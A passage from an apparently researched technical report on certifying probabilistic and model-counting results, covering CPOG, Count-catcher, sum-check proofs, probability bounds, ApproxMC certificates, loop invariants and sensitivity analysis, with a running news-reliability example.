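The weakness of MICE for this purpose is instead that it certifies only unweighted counts. It also can't reuse its work when the same piece of a circuit appears in several places. *The Relative Strength of #SAT Proof Systems* (Beyersdorff, Fichte and colleagues, 2024) showed that better engineering can't fully close this gap. Any MICE proof can be translated into a CPOG proof that isn't much longer, but some formulas have short CPOG proofs while their shortest MICE proofs are exponentially long.

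*Certifying Projected Knowledge Compilation* (Bryant, Tan and Heule, 2025) extends CPOG to projected counting, which counts the settings of some chosen statements for which some setting of the remaining statements makes the formula true. This helps because translations into formulas often add auxiliary statements. If the other statements don't fully determine these, an ordinary count includes the same world several times. A projected count over the probabilistic facts includes each choice of facts once.

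The certificate must then show that a suitable setting of the auxiliary statements exists for every choice the circuit accepts, so the circuit also stores such settings. This made the circuits a median of 34 times larger. To keep the files manageable, the team left out the proof that the circuit implies the formula and had the checker reconstruct that proof from the circuit. Of 389 formulas from the 2024 competitions, D4 compiled 175 within 1,000 seconds, and the fast checker verified 172 of those. Certification took a median of 2.95 times as long as compilation. A second checker is proved correct down to its machine code, so the recipient doesn't have to trust a compiler such as Lean's. It verified 156 of the 172 and ran out of memory on the other 16.

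### Counts as theorems

Even a checker that has been proved correct only outputs a number for a given file. Fichte and Szeider's *count-catcher* (2026) turns a CPOG certificate into a Lean theorem stating that a given formula has exactly *N* solutions, which other proofs can then use. Its largest example is a theorem that there are exactly 108,776,032,459,082,956,800 eight-by-eight grids in which each of eight symbols appears once in every row and column. This theorem combines 737 certified counts, whose certificates fill almost eight terabytes, and took 90 hours of computing in Lean.

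Count-catcher produced theorems for 96 of the 180 competition formulas. Of the others, D4 failed on 57, the proof-writing program failed on 26, and one had a 127-gigabyte certificate that took too long to check. Allowing more time for writing proofs raised the total to 104. The checks took about a quarter of the time that CPOG's own proved checker needed, so the main obstacle is now producing certificates.

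Fichte and Szeider also tested the existing checkers. The fast C checker, which had produced the 111 successes in the earlier experiment, reported a wrong count for 7 of 91 certificates. When it simplified a number, it used only the last nine digits to decide which factors of 2 or 5 to divide out. If the whole number wasn't divisible by those factors, it dropped the remainder. In one case it reported 8,281,581,627,129,036,755 when the true count was 8,281,581,627,129,350,099. The first 13 digits agree, so a person comparing the numbers could easily miss the difference, and it would disappear in a probability rounded to 78%. The fault was in the final arithmetic, not the check of the circuit, and changing one line fixed it.

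The proved checker gave the correct count for all 91. However, its proof relied on two unproved lemmas from a software library. Fichte and Szeider supplied proofs that avoid these lemmas, and the program didn't need to change. Neither discovery revealed a wrong circuit, but both concerned parts that users had been trusting. Fichte and Szeider also point out that the proved checker for projected counting guarantees only that the formula and the circuit agree, so its theorem does not cover the count computed from the circuit.

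Users of Count-catcher have to trust Lean's compiler as well as its small logical core. The core could in principle check everything, but it needed 24 seconds for a tiny puzzle that compiled code checked in 16 milliseconds, so the tool runs compiled code. To look for mistakes in the definitions, the developers ran the checker on more than twelve million small certificates, most of them deliberately damaged. It accepted only certificates with correct counts.

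Count-catcher's main limitation for probabilities is that it ignores weights. CPOG's toolchain handles them, but the new theorems cover only plain counts, and Fichte and Szeider say that supporting weighted counts would require changing both the circuit check and the theorem. Until then, one can express a probability as a plain count by replacing each fact with a ten-sided die. The feed is accurate on eight of its die's ten faces, the first report is faithful on nine, and the second on seven. Of the 1,000 possible rolls of the three dice, 776 make the claim true. Using dice makes the formula longer, especially if the probabilities have many decimal places.

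### The uncertified step from program to formula

All these certificates start from a formula, but an AI system that uses ProbLog writes a program, which must first be converted into a formula. *Inference and learning in probabilistic logic programs using weighted Boolean formulas* (2013) describes the conversion. The first stage, grounding, replaces variables with named individuals and keeps only the rules that could affect the query. The converter then breaks any loops, writes the "exactly when" conditions, and adds the evidence and the weights.

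A mistake at any stage produces a formula with the wrong probability, and the rest of the chain will certify it. Mistakes are most likely in handling loops. In the 2013 paper's example, two friends are each stressed with probability 0.2, and each influences the other with probability 0.3. A person smokes if they are stressed, or if the other smokes and influences them. The first friend therefore smokes with probability 1 − 0.8 × (1 − 0.2 × 0.3) = 0.248.

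If the converter doesn't break the loop, the formula also allows a world in which neither friend is stressed but each smokes because the other does. The facts in this world have probability 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.0576, which raises the weighted count to 0.306. A CPOG certificate for 0.306 would be valid, even though the probability is wrong. Projected counting wouldn't correct the error, since it would include the same unsupported world.

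The 2013 paper proves that its conversion method is correct, but on paper and for the method in general. This doesn't guarantee that a particular piece of software follows the method. There appears to be no published tool that certifies the conversion of an individual ProbLog program, and no converter that anyone has proved correct in a system such as Lean. Related work covers parts of the problem:

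- *Inconsistency Proofs for ASP* (2019) introduces certificates for answer set programs, with proof steps for both the "exactly when" conditions and loops. They show that a program has no stable model, but they don't certify counts or probabilities.
- *Bottom-Up Grounding in the Probabilistic Logic Programming System Fusemate* (2023) proves that restricting grounding to the rules relevant to a query leaves its probability unchanged. This is again a theorem about a method.
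- *The Chase in Lean* (2026) formalises a related family of rule languages in Lean. It suggests building a verified implementation on top of this library.

A converter that has been proved correct may be more practical than a certificate for each conversion. According to *Inference and learning in probabilistic logic programs using weighted Boolean formulas*, conversion is fast compared with inference, so a checker could usually repeat it instead of relying on the producer. Proving the loop-breaking procedure correct would be the difficult part, but it would only have to be done once. Very large groundings would still be a problem, because the checker would have to build them too.

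Another route is to adapt a method used in Count-catcher. To move from formulas to grids, its developers proved a lemma that each solution of the formula corresponds to exactly one grid. A similar lemma could state that each solution of a formula corresponds to one choice of facts that makes the ProbLog query true. Someone would have to prove it separately for each program or family of programs. For the grids, the lemmas and the code that generates the formula took almost a thousand lines in total. For a program without loops, such as the news example, a person can check the correspondence by hand.

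### Why some certificates must be long

Better engineering could shorten many certificates, but probably not all of them. A certificate is short if its length is at most some fixed power of the formula's length. If every exact count had a short certificate that a fast program could check, then every unsatisfiable formula would have a short certificate that it has zero solutions. Since every question in NP translates into satisfiability, NP would then equal coNP, the class of questions whose "no" answers have short certificates. Most complexity theorists believe the two classes differ, because there seems to be no general way to give a short proof that something doesn't exist.

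If every exact count had a short certificate, all questions about whether a player has a winning strategy over a fixed number of moves would belong to NP, even though they appear to get harder with each additional move. By Toda's theorem, a fast program that can obtain exact counts can answer any such question. A certificate for the answer could list each count the program used, along with that count's own certificate.

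The argument also covers probabilities, because ProbLog can express all of these counts. The faster 3-SAT algorithms of October 2026 don't affect the argument. A record of one of their runs could serve as a certificate, but its length would still grow faster than any polynomial in the formula's length.

A CPOG certificate can be long because of the circuit, which can be enormous for some formulas, or because of the proof that the formula implies the circuit. Beyersdorff and colleagues note that checking this implication without help is as hard as any problem in coNP, even for the restricted circuits that D4 produces. Checking that the circuit implies the formula is always easy relative to the size of the circuit, so the 2025 extension could leave that step to the checker.

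Long proofs also occur in practice. *Making IP = PSPACE Practical* (Couillard, Czerner and colleagues, 2023) mentions petabyte-sized proofs for difficult SAT problems. Few recipients could download proofs that large, let alone check them.

### Questioning the producer

A recipient can avoid long certificates by asking the producer questions and accepting a tiny risk of error. The sum-check protocol, which Carsten Lund, Lance Fortnow, Howard Karloff and Noam Nisan developed around 1990, turns logic into arithmetic so that a checker with little computing power can test a huge sum this way.

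In the news example, let *f*, *a* and *b* stand for the feed, the first report and the second report, with 1 for true and 0 for false. "And" becomes multiplication, and "*a* or *b*" becomes *a* + *b* − *ab*. The claim is therefore *f*(*a* + *b* − *ab*), which equals 1 in the three worlds where the claim is true and 0 in the other five. To avoid decimals, multiply each probability by 10. The feed's weight is then 2 + 6*f*, which is 8 if it is accurate and 2 if it isn't. The reports have weights 1 + 8*a* and 3 + 4*b*. The producer claims that

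(2 + 6*f*)(1 + 8*a*)(3 + 4*b*) × *f*(*a* + *b* − *ab*)

adds up to 776 over the eight worlds, which corresponds to a probability of 776/1,000.

The checker doesn't add up the eight values. Instead, it asks the producer to add over the two reports only and to send the result as a polynomial in *f*. An honest producer sends 97*f*(2 + 6*f*). The checker confirms that the values at *f* = 0 and *f* = 1 add up to 776. It then picks a random number, say 5, and puts it in place of *f*. No world has *f* = 5, but the polynomial still has a value there, 15,520. The producer now has to show that the remaining sum, with *f* fixed at 5, equals 15,520. The same procedure then deals with the two reports:

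| Statement | Producer's polynomial | Values at 0 and 1 | Random number | New value to justify |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feed | 97*f*(2 + 6*f*) | 0 + 776 = 776 | *f* = 5 | 15,520 |
| First report | 160(1 + 8*a*)(7 + 3*a*) | 1,120 + 14,400 = 15,520 | *a* = 3 | 64,000 |
| Second report | 4,000(3 + 4*b*)(3 − 2*b*) | 36,000 + 28,000 = 64,000 | *b* = 7 | −1,364,000 |

Finally, the checker itself puts 5, 3 and 7 into the original expression. It gets 32 × 25 × 31 × (−55) = −1,364,000, which matches, so it accepts the claim.

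Suppose the producer had claimed 877 instead. It would have needed a polynomial whose values at 0 and 1 add up to 877, so it couldn't have sent the true one. Two different polynomials of degree two agree at no more than two points. Unless the checker's random number is one of those points, the producer has to justify another false value in the next round. In the last step, the checker computes the value itself and finds the mismatch. If the checker picks from 10<sup>18</sup> numbers, a false claim passes all three rounds with a probability of at most 6 in 10<sup>18</sup>. Real systems do the arithmetic modulo a large prime, which keeps the numbers from growing.

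With 300 facts, there are more than 10<sup>90</sup> worlds, but the checker needs only 300 rounds and one evaluation of the formula. *A Survey of Interactive Verifiable Computing* (2025) gives the general result that a checker can verify the number of solutions of any formula in polynomial time this way. This doesn't contradict the limit on short certificates, because the checker must be able to verify those with certainty and without asking questions. The producer still has to do the hard computation.

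For decades the protocol had little practical use in automated reasoning, because the standard proofs assume a producer that goes through every world. Couillard and colleagues combined a version of it with binary decision diagrams, a type of compiled circuit that tests the statements in a fixed order. Their tool, blic, counts the solutions of formulas that may also contain "for all" and "there is". Answering the checker's questions increases the producer's work by only a constant factor, and the checker's running time was negligible. The risk of accepting a wrong answer was at most one in 10<sup>10</sup>, and repeating the protocol reduces it further. Blic was competitive with leading solvers on standard test problems, but these were yes-or-no problems, not probabilistic models.

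*A Resolution-Based Interactive Proof System for UNSAT* (2024) describes another implemented protocol, based on a classic procedure for showing that a formula has no solution. Neither tool handles weights, although the worked example shows that the protocol itself can.

A record of such a conversation convinces only the checker that asked the questions, because anyone else would have to trust that the producer didn't know the random numbers in advance. A standard remedy, the Fiat–Shamir method, computes each "random" number by applying a cryptographic hash function to the messages so far. The record then becomes a certificate that anyone can check later, as long as the producer can't find messages whose hashes let a false claim pass the check.

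*Sable* (Solberg, 2026) uses sum-check and the Fiat–Shamir method to prove that a particular language model produced a particular text. For the 32-billion-parameter model Qwen2.5-32B and a sequence of 4,096 tokens, generating the proof took 92.5 seconds on one graphics processor. The proof is 135 mebibytes, and checking it takes 19 seconds on a single processor core. According to Solberg, Anthropic's FlashProve handles a model with about 400 billion parameters, keeps the weights secret and has a protocol proved sound in Lean.

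These systems could certify where an elicited probability came from. If a producer says that a certain model gave the feed a reliability of 0.8, a proof could confirm that the model gave that answer to that question, but not that 0.8 is accurate. Sable's proofs apply to a version of the model that uses only whole-number arithmetic. In a test on Wikipedia text, this version's most likely next token matched the original model's at 86.3% of positions, so the two versions could give different probabilities for the same statement.

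## Certificates for bounds and estimates

An exact certificate needs a model that determines a single probability and a circuit small enough to build. If either is missing, a producer can still certify a range that contains the probability, or an estimate that is probably close to it.

### Bounds without independence

ProbLog gets 0.776 for the news example by treating the feed and the two reports as independent. Suppose the author knows the three probabilities (0.8 for the feed, 0.9 and 0.7 for the reports) but not how the events are related. Many distributions then fit these probabilities, and Nilsson (1986), in *Probabilistic Logic*, asks how low and how high a statement's probability can be across all such distributions.

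Let p₁ to p₈ be the unknown probabilities of the eight worlds, in the order of the earlier table. The claim is true in the first three, so the task is to find the lowest and highest values of p₁ + p₂ + p₃ under these conditions:

- p₁ + p₂ + p₃ + p₄ = 0.8, because the feed is accurate in these worlds
- p₁ + p₂ + p₅ + p₆ = 0.9, for the first report
- p₁ + p₃ + p₅ + p₇ = 0.7, for the second report
- all eight add up to 1, and none is negative

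This is a linear programme, a problem in which both the quantity to optimise and the conditions are weighted sums of the unknowns. The lowest value is 0.7 and the highest is 0.8. The following two distributions reach them, with probability 0 for the worlds not shown:

| feed | r1 | r2 | claim | Lowest case | Highest case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| true | true | true | true | 0.7 | 0.6 |
| true | true | false | true | 0 | 0.1 |
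| true | false | true | true | 0 | 0.1 |
| true | false | false | false | 0.1 | 0 |
| false | true | false | false | 0.2 | 0.2 |

The table proves that the interval can't be narrower. To prove that it is wide enough, write 1 for true and 0 for false and consider two inequalities:

claim ≥ feed + r1 − 1

claim ≤ feed

The right side of the first inequality is 1 only when the feed is accurate and the first report is faithful, and in that case the claim is true. Otherwise the right side is 0 or less. The second inequality holds because both rules for the claim require the feed to be accurate. An inequality that holds in every world also holds for averages over worlds, and the average of a statement's truth value is its probability. The claim's probability is therefore at least 0.8 + 0.9 − 1 = 0.7 and at most 0.8.

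A certificate for such a bound is a list of coefficients, one for each input, plus a constant. The duality theorem of linear programming guarantees that, for each end of the interval, some inequality of this form gives the exact value. Neither inequality above uses the second report's reliability, so the interval would be the same if that reliability were unknown. The upper bound relies on the closed-world assumption, so if the claim could also be true for other reasons, only the lower bound would hold.

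Nilsson also describes how to get a single number by choosing the distribution with the greatest entropy, which adds the least information to the inputs. With only three separate probabilities as inputs, this is the independent distribution, so the answer is again 0.776. Every distribution consistent with the inputs gives a value between 0.7 and 0.8, so a manager who acts on anything above 50% doesn't need to know whether the reports are independent.

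### When the inequalities are hard to check

Each inequality above restates a single rule of the program, so checking it takes one step. Other bounds follow from adding multiples of several rules, and the certificate lists the rules and their multipliers. *Polynomial-time probabilistic reasoning with partial observations via implicit learning in probability logics* (2018) describes a version of Nilsson's logic that keeps only a chosen set of inequalities. An algorithm can find the best bound from this set in polynomial time, but that bound may be looser than the one the full logic gives.

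In general, the checker has to confirm that no world violates the inequality. Nilsson considered it impractical to list the worlds for even a dozen or so sentences. According to *Quantitative Logic Reasoning* (2019), most later algorithms use linear programming techniques such as column generation, which starts with a few worlds and repeatedly adds one that would improve the bound. When no such world exists, the current inequality holds in every world. The producer can show that none exists with the kind of proof that SAT solvers output.

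Showing that a probability could be as low as 0.7 is easier than showing that it can't be lower. For the first, the producer supplies one distribution, which never needs more than *n* + 1 worlds for *n* input probabilities. The second may need a very long proof. The same applies to coherence. The producer can always show that a coherent list of probabilities is coherent by supplying a small distribution that fits it. An incoherent list always allows a Dutch book, but confirming that the bets lose in every world can be hard. Deciding whether a list is coherent is NP-complete, even for some types of formula whose ordinary satisfiability is easy to decide.

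A system's conditional probabilities may also be incompatible with any joint distribution. In *On the Complexity of the Compatibility Problem for Succinctly Encoded Conditional Distributions*, Emerson (2026) studies whether a model that gives the probability of *x* given *y* and of *y* given *x*, as a neural network might, can have derived both from one joint distribution. For example, suppose a system gives the first supplier an 80% chance of being on time when the second is and a 50% chance when it isn't, but gives the second a 60% chance whether or not the first is on time. The first two probabilities imply that the deliveries are dependent, while the third implies that they are independent, so no joint distribution fits them all.

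If all the probabilities are positive, two values of *x* and two of *y* are always enough to show such a conflict. But a model of many variables has exponentially many such combinations, and Emerson proves that deciding compatibility is coNP-complete. A producer can therefore give a short proof that such a system is incoherent, but there is probably no general short certificate that it is coherent. If some probabilities can be zero, the problem is PSPACE-complete, which most theorists believe is even harder.

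### Why intervals widen

Without an independence assumption, the probabilities of error can add up at every step. If P has probability *a* and "if P then Q" has probability *b*, Nilsson's bounds put the probability of Q between *a* + *b* − 1 and *b*. Suppose an argument starts from a statement with probability 0.95 and applies ten such rules in a row, each with probability 0.95. The conclusion's probability could be as high as 0.95, or as low as 1 − 11 × 0.05 = 0.45 if no two of the eleven possible failures occur together. After nineteen rules the lower bound reaches zero. ProbLog would treat the starting statement and the rules as independent facts and give 0.57 for the ten-rule argument.

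That widening is unavoidable given the inputs, but working rule by rule can widen the interval further. In the news example, the probability of "feed and r1" is between 0.7 and 0.8, and that of "feed and r2" is between 0.5 and 0.7. From these two intervals alone, the probability that at least one holds is between 0.7 and 1. The upper bound has risen from 0.8 to 1 because the calculation leaves out the fact that both parts need the same feed. Here the familiar double-counting mistake makes the answer vague instead of wrong. *Belief Maintenance in Bayesian Networks* (2013) notes the same weakness in INFERNO, an early system that passed bounds from one statement to the next.

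*Anytime Deduction for Probabilistic Logic* (Frisch and Haddawy, 1992) reduces this loss by allowing several derivations of the same statement. Its system starts with the interval from 0 to 1, derives more intervals with a fixed set of rules and keeps their overlap. In the news example, adding the rule that a statement can't be more probable than anything it implies gives "at most 0.8" and restores the exact interval. In one of the paper's examples, chaining simple rules gives an interval from 0 to 0.8 for the joint probability of two statements. Combining the rules that share a premise, and then those that share a conclusion, narrows it to between 0.3 and 0.4, the best possible interval.

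Each derivation is a proof that a person or a small program can follow line by line. The interval is correct whenever the search stops, so a producer with little time can certify a wide interval and narrow it later. Frisch and Haddawy prove that their inference rules find the narrowest interval when every rule in the problem is certain and links one basic statement to another. They don't claim this for all problems.

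### Estimating a count

When the model fixes a probability but the exact computation is too large, approximate counting can estimate the number of worlds in which a formula is true. ApproxMC, a leading program for this, uses random parity constraints. Each constraint selects about half of the statements at random and requires the number of true ones among them to be even or odd, as decided by a coin toss. Any given world satisfies such a constraint with probability 1/2, and the outcomes for any two worlds are independent. Each constraint therefore removes about half of the solutions, however they are distributed. ApproxMC adds constraints until few enough solutions remain to list, then doubles the number of remaining solutions once for each constraint.

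The version of the news example with ten-sided dice has 776 solutions. Four constraints leave 776/16 = 48.5 of them on average. If 50 remain in one run, the estimate is 50 × 16 = 800, or a probability of 0.80. A single run with four constraints is typically off by about 14%.

A single run can give a poor estimate, so ApproxMC repeats the run with new constraints and takes the median. In its guarantee, ε limits the size of the error and δ limits the risk of exceeding it. With probability at least 1 − δ, the estimate is between the true count divided by 1 + ε and the true count multiplied by 1 + ε. In the usual tests, ε is 0.8 and δ is 0.2. Each run misses this range with probability at most 0.36. The median of nine runs can miss it only if at least five do, which has a probability of at most about 0.19.

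A factor of 1.8 is too coarse for a claim of 78%, because an estimate of 0.776 would be compatible with any true probability from 0.43 to 1. Estimating the probability that the claim is false gives a narrower range. An estimate of 0.224 would put that probability between about 0.12 and 0.40, and so the probability that the claim is true between 0.60 and 0.88. Estimating the claim directly with ε reduced to 0.05 would give a range of about 0.74 to 0.81, but each round would then have to list up to about 4,500 solutions instead of 73. The guarantee is most useful for rare events. An estimated risk of one in a million is still informative if the true risk could be anywhere from 0.6 to 1.8 in a million, and ordinary sampling would need millions of samples to detect it.

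### Certifying an estimate

Tan, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Formally Certified Approximate Model Counting*, divide the work into two parts. They proved the algorithm's guarantee once, in the proof assistant Isabelle/HOL. For each run, a checker derived from that proof then verifies that ApproxMC followed the algorithm. For a typical round, the certificate contains:

1. The number of constraints, *m*.
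2. At least 73 solutions that satisfy the first *m* − 1 constraints, which shows that the program did not stop too late.
3. All the solutions that satisfy all *m* constraints, of which there must be fewer than 73.

The checker substitutes each solution into the formula. A solver proves that no solution is missing from the third list, and a second verified program checks that proof. ApproxMC may try many values of *m* before it finds the right one, but the certificate needs to cover only the last, so the number of these proofs depends on δ and not on the size of the formula. In a small example with 180 solutions, the certified estimate was 184.

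In tests on 1,896 problems, ApproxMC solved 1,211 within 5,000 seconds, and the version that writes certificates solved 1,202. The checker fully certified 1,018 of those, or 84.7%, under the same limits on time and memory. It ran out of memory on 138 and out of time on 46. On average, successful checks took 4.6 times as long as counting. Much of the success came from a new proof format that handles parity constraints directly. With existing proof methods, the checker certified at most 623.

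The work also exposed errors that users had not reported. The underlying solver had a bug that its usual random tests could not find, ApproxMC's random choices were slightly biased, and certain starting values could send it into an endless loop. One step of the published proof needed the extra condition that ε is at most 1. The certified version lacks some recent improvements. With better preprocessing and a newer algorithm, ApproxMC solves 1,787 of the same problems, but without certificates.

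The guarantee holds only if the bits are random, and no certificate can show that they are. A dishonest producer could mislead the recipient by running the algorithm correctly with different bits and reporting only the run it liked. With δ at 0.2, up to a fifth of all choices of bits can give an estimate outside the range, so a few attempts might be enough to find one. The recipient or a public source should therefore supply the bits after the producer has committed to a formula.

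Computing the bits from a hash of the formula, as in the Fiat–Shamir method, would not solve the problem at this value of δ, because the producer could reorder the formula's conditions until the hash gave favourable bits. A much smaller δ would make this impractical without adding many rounds, since the number of rounds grows only with the logarithm of 1/δ.

In *Efficient Certified Reasoning for Binarized Neural Networks*, Yang, Tan and colleagues (2025) later extended the method to small neural networks in which every neuron outputs 0 or 1, so that a formula can describe the network exactly. They count the inputs that differ from a reference input in only a few bits but change the network's output. Dividing this count by the total number of inputs that close to the reference gives the probability that a random small change alters the output.

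Of 960 such questions, the 2024 tools fully certified 41 and the new tools certified 827. The old tools translated each neuron into many simple conditions with extra statements, and the certificates had to list a value for each extra statement. The new tools handle a neuron as a single condition. Writing certificates again revealed a bug in the solver. The results still depend on trusted random bits. In their October 2026 review of certified counting, Fichte and Szeider cite only the 2024 work for approximate counts.

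### Programs with loops and continuous quantities

Suppose a program requests an answer from a source and tries again whenever it gets none. Each request returns a correct answer with probability 0.5, a wrong answer with probability 0.1 and nothing with probability 0.4. The number of requests has no limit, so there is no finite list of worlds whose probabilities can be added up, but a short argument can still bound the probability that the program ends with a wrong answer.

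The producer proposes an upper bound, say 0.2, that should hold at the start of every round. The checker assumes that it holds for the next round and calculates the probability for the current one, which is 0.1 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.18. This is no more than 0.2, so the bound is valid however long the loop runs. A proposed bound of 0.1 fails because 0.1 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.14, which exceeds 0.1. The exact probability is 1/6, and any bound at or above it passes. In larger programs, the proposed bound is a formula that depends on the program's variables and is called an invariant.

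The reversed test does not work for lower bounds. If the source never answered, the program would run forever, so the probability of a wrong answer would be 0. But a proposed lower bound of 1 would pass the test, because the probability calculated for the current round would be 1 × 1 = 1. Following the loop for a fixed number of rounds and ignoring the rest gives a safe lower bound. Three rounds give 0.1 + 0.04 + 0.016 = 0.156, so the probability is between 0.156 and 0.2.

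*Caesar* (Schröer, Batz and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool of the same name that automates such checks. Users write the program, the bound and the invariant, and choose a proof rule for each loop. The tool supports about ten rules and warns about unsound combinations, such as the reversed test above. One example is a protocol that sends packets over a channel that loses each transmission with probability 0.01. The protocol gives up after too many failed attempts at the same packet. The bound on the probability of giving up is 1 − (1 − 0.01<sup>tries</sup>)<sup>packets</sup>, which is about 0.1% for three tries and a thousand packets.

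The annotated program is the certificate, since anyone can rerun Caesar on it. They must trust both Caesar's translation of the program into logic and Z3, the solver that checks the result. Finding an invariant can take considerable skill, and no tool can verify every true bound. Even deciding whether a program finishes with probability 1 is harder than the halting problem, which no algorithm can solve.

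A proof may be able to ignore parts of a program. Schröer, Haase and Katoen (2025), in *Error Localization, Certificates, and Hints for Probabilistic Program Verification via Slicing*, extended Caesar to search for these parts. In their example, a computer sends a packet by one of two routes with equal probability. One route never fails and the other loses 0.05% of packets, and the goal is to show that at least 99% arrive. Each route meets this goal by itself, so the shorter proof leaves out how the computer chooses between them. This proof is also more general, because the bound holds even if the choice is not random or is made maliciously.

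Similar methods can bound conditional probabilities in programs with continuous quantities such as temperatures. *Quantitative Verification of Omega-regular Properties in Probabilistic Programming* (Wang, Bai and colleagues, 2025) uses barrier certificates to bound the probability of events that depend on an entire run, for example that a temperature always stayed below a limit, given that an alarm eventually sounded. A basic barrier certificate is a function of the program's state that is never negative, is at least 1 in every bad state and does not increase on average from one step to the next. Its starting value is therefore an upper limit on the probability of ever reaching a bad state.

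Wang and colleagues developed certificates that give upper and lower bounds for events that must eventually stop and for events that must keep recurring. They bound a conditional probability by bounding its numerator and denominator separately. If the probability that the event and the evidence both occur is between 0.30 and 0.32, and the probability of the evidence is between 0.50 and 0.55, then the conditional probability is between 0.30/0.55 ≈ 0.55 and 0.32/0.50 = 0.64. When the evidence is rare, the denominator is small, so even slight uncertainty about it can widen this range considerably. Their prototype, TPInfer, computes these bounds automatically.

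### Checking a result against one's own data

Every certificate described so far starts from a given model. *Publicly-Verifiable Certificates for Statistical Algorithms* (Ngo and Kim, 2026) describes certificates that let a recipient test the result of a data analysis against a different source of data. The method covers algorithms that learn from data only through averages, such as the share of cases in which a feed was accurate, and that tolerate errors of up to τ in those averages. Many machine-learning methods work this way, including gradient descent, which repeatedly estimates how a small change to the model's parameters would affect the average error.

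Such an algorithm chooses each question based on earlier answers. If it keeps using the same data, it can start to fit accidental features of that data. To avoid this, the best known methods need a number of cases that grows roughly with √*k* for *k* questions. For a fixed list of questions, the required number grows much more slowly, with log *k*.

The certificate is the list of answers the producer obtained. The recipient runs the algorithm again but takes each answer from the list, which reveals every question the algorithm asked. These questions are now fixed, so the recipient can test all the answers at once on a modest sample. By a standard bound, about 16,000 cases are enough to test 10,000 answers to within 0.02, with a 5% risk that any estimate is further off. A million answers would need about 22,000 cases. This works only if the producer had no access to the recipient's sample,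 since it could otherwise choose answers to fit that sample.

The producer's data may come from a different population than the recipient's. If the recipient accepts the certificate, the result is valid for the recipient's population with high probability, whatever data the producer used. A newsroom could use its own records to test another organisation's model of source reliability. If the populations differ in ways that affect the answers, the recipient may have to reject an honest certificate. "Valid" here means only that the result meets the goal set for the algorithm, so a certificate can be valid even if that goal was badly chosen.

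The method saves data but not computing time, because the recipient has to rerun the algorithm. Ngo and Kim prove that, for some learning problems, the recipient must ask an enormous number of questions under any protocol of this type. For algorithms that make random choices, they use the Fiat–Shamir method. Their proof for this case treats the hash function as perfectly random and requires the algorithm to draw new random values at only a fixed number of points. They need neither condition for algorithms that make no random choices.

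These certificates make different assertions and leave different things for the recipient to trust, in addition to the checking software:

| Certificate | What it asserts | What the recipient must also trust |
|---|---|---|
| Inequality that holds in every world | The probability is at least or at most a stated value, however the events depend on each other | The input probabilities and the rules |
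| Distribution that fits the inputs | The inputs are coherent, and the probability could be this low or high | The rules |
| ApproxMC certificate | The count is within a factor of 1 + ε, except with probability δ | The formula and the random bits |
| Loop invariant in Caesar | The probability is at most or at least a stated value, however long the loop runs | The program as a description of the situation |
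| Barrier certificates in TPInfer | The probability, given the evidence, is within a stated interval | The program and its continuous distributions |
| Ngo and Kim's list of answers | The result is valid for the recipient's population, with high probability | The recipient's own sample and, for randomised algorithms, the hash function |

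## How far the answer moves when the inputs change

The certificate for the news example proves that inputs of 0.8, 0.9 and 0.7 give a probability of 0.776. If a language model supplied those inputs, it could have given different ones in a new conversation, since its separate answers often contradict each other. Sensitivity analysis measures how much such differences would change the final probability.

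### Derivatives from a compiled circuit

Let *f*, *a* and *b* be the probabilities of the feed, the first report and the second report. The claim then has probability *f*(*a* + *b* − *ab*). The derivative for an input is the rate at which the answer changes when only that input changes:

| Input | Formula | Derivative |
|---|---|---|
| Feed | *a* + *b* − *ab* | 0.97 |
| First report | *f*(1 − *b*) | 0.24 |
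| Second report | *f*(1 − *a*) | 0.08 |

If the feed's reliability is 0.7 instead of 0.8, the probability of the claim falls by 0.097, to 0.679. The same error in the second report lowers it by only 0.008. Someone with time to check only one input should therefore check the feed.

Each derivative is also the difference between the claim's probability when the fact is certainly true and when it is certainly false. The claim has probability 0.80 if the first report is faithful and 0.56 if it is garbled, so the derivative for that report is 0.24. The answer is linear in each input, so the derivative gives the exact effect of changing one input by any amount. When several inputs change together, the derivatives give only an approximation. Lowering all three by 0.1 gives 0.644, while the estimate from the derivatives is 0.647.

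A compiled circuit yields all the derivatives in one extra pass, from the output down to the inputs. In the circuit certified earlier, A = (not r1) × r2 = 0.07, B = r1 + A = 0.97, and C = feed × B. The downward pass works as follows:

1. C is the feed times B, so the feed's derivative is the value of B, 0.97, and B's derivative is the value of the feed, 0.8.
2. B is a sum, so r1 and A both inherit 0.8.
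3. A is a product, so r2 gets 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.08 and "not r1" gets 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56.
4. Raising r1 lowers "not r1" by the same amount, so the total for r1 is 0.80 − 0.56 = 0.24.

This pass visits each operation once, so computing a thousand derivatives takes little more computation than a single answer. A CPOG certificate covers every choice of input probabilities, so the recipient can run the pass on the certified circuit without relying on the producer to say which inputs matter.

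Lines with variables need more care because one number applies to many facts. Raising the input in `0.9::honest(X)` to 0.95 increases the probability that all of a hundred reporters are honest from 0.003% to 0.6%, and raising it to 0.99 gives 37%. Extrapolating from the derivative at 0.9 would give only 0.03% for an input of 0.99, because the answer depends on the hundredth power of the input.

### Small inputs with large effects

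In the news example, the answer's derivative with respect to each input is no more than 1. Evidence can raise it above 1. Suppose an alarm is 100 times as likely to go off when a machine is faulty as when it is working. Multiplying the odds of a fault before the alarm by this likelihood ratio gives the odds afterwards. If the prior probability of a fault is 0.001, the odds rise from 1:999 to 100:999, and the posterior probability is 0.09. If the prior is 0.01, the posterior is 0.50. A difference of 0.009 in the input therefore changes the answer by 0.41. Someone judging an unfamiliar event may have no basis for choosing between one in a thousand and one in a hundred.

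Errors in likelihood ratios also multiply. If an argument combines ten independent pieces of evidence and overstates each ratio by a factor of two, the final odds are 1,024 times too high. Participants in the Rootclaim debate on the origin of Covid-19 combined evidence in this way on a larger scale.

Chan and Darwiche's *When do Numbers Really Matter?* (2011, first published in 2002) found similar effects in a small Bayesian network about a fire alarm. Someone reports that people are leaving a building, but there is no smoke. The network gives a probability of 0.50 that somebody tampered with the alarm and 0.03 that there is a fire. An expert might think that the probability of tampering should be at least 0.65. Chan and Darwiche's tool, SamIam, found that either of two changes to a single input would achieve this: raising the prior probability of tampering from 0.02 to 0.036, or lowering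 the probability of a false report from 0.01 to 0.0047. No change to any single input for fire, smoke, the alarm or people leaving would be enough.

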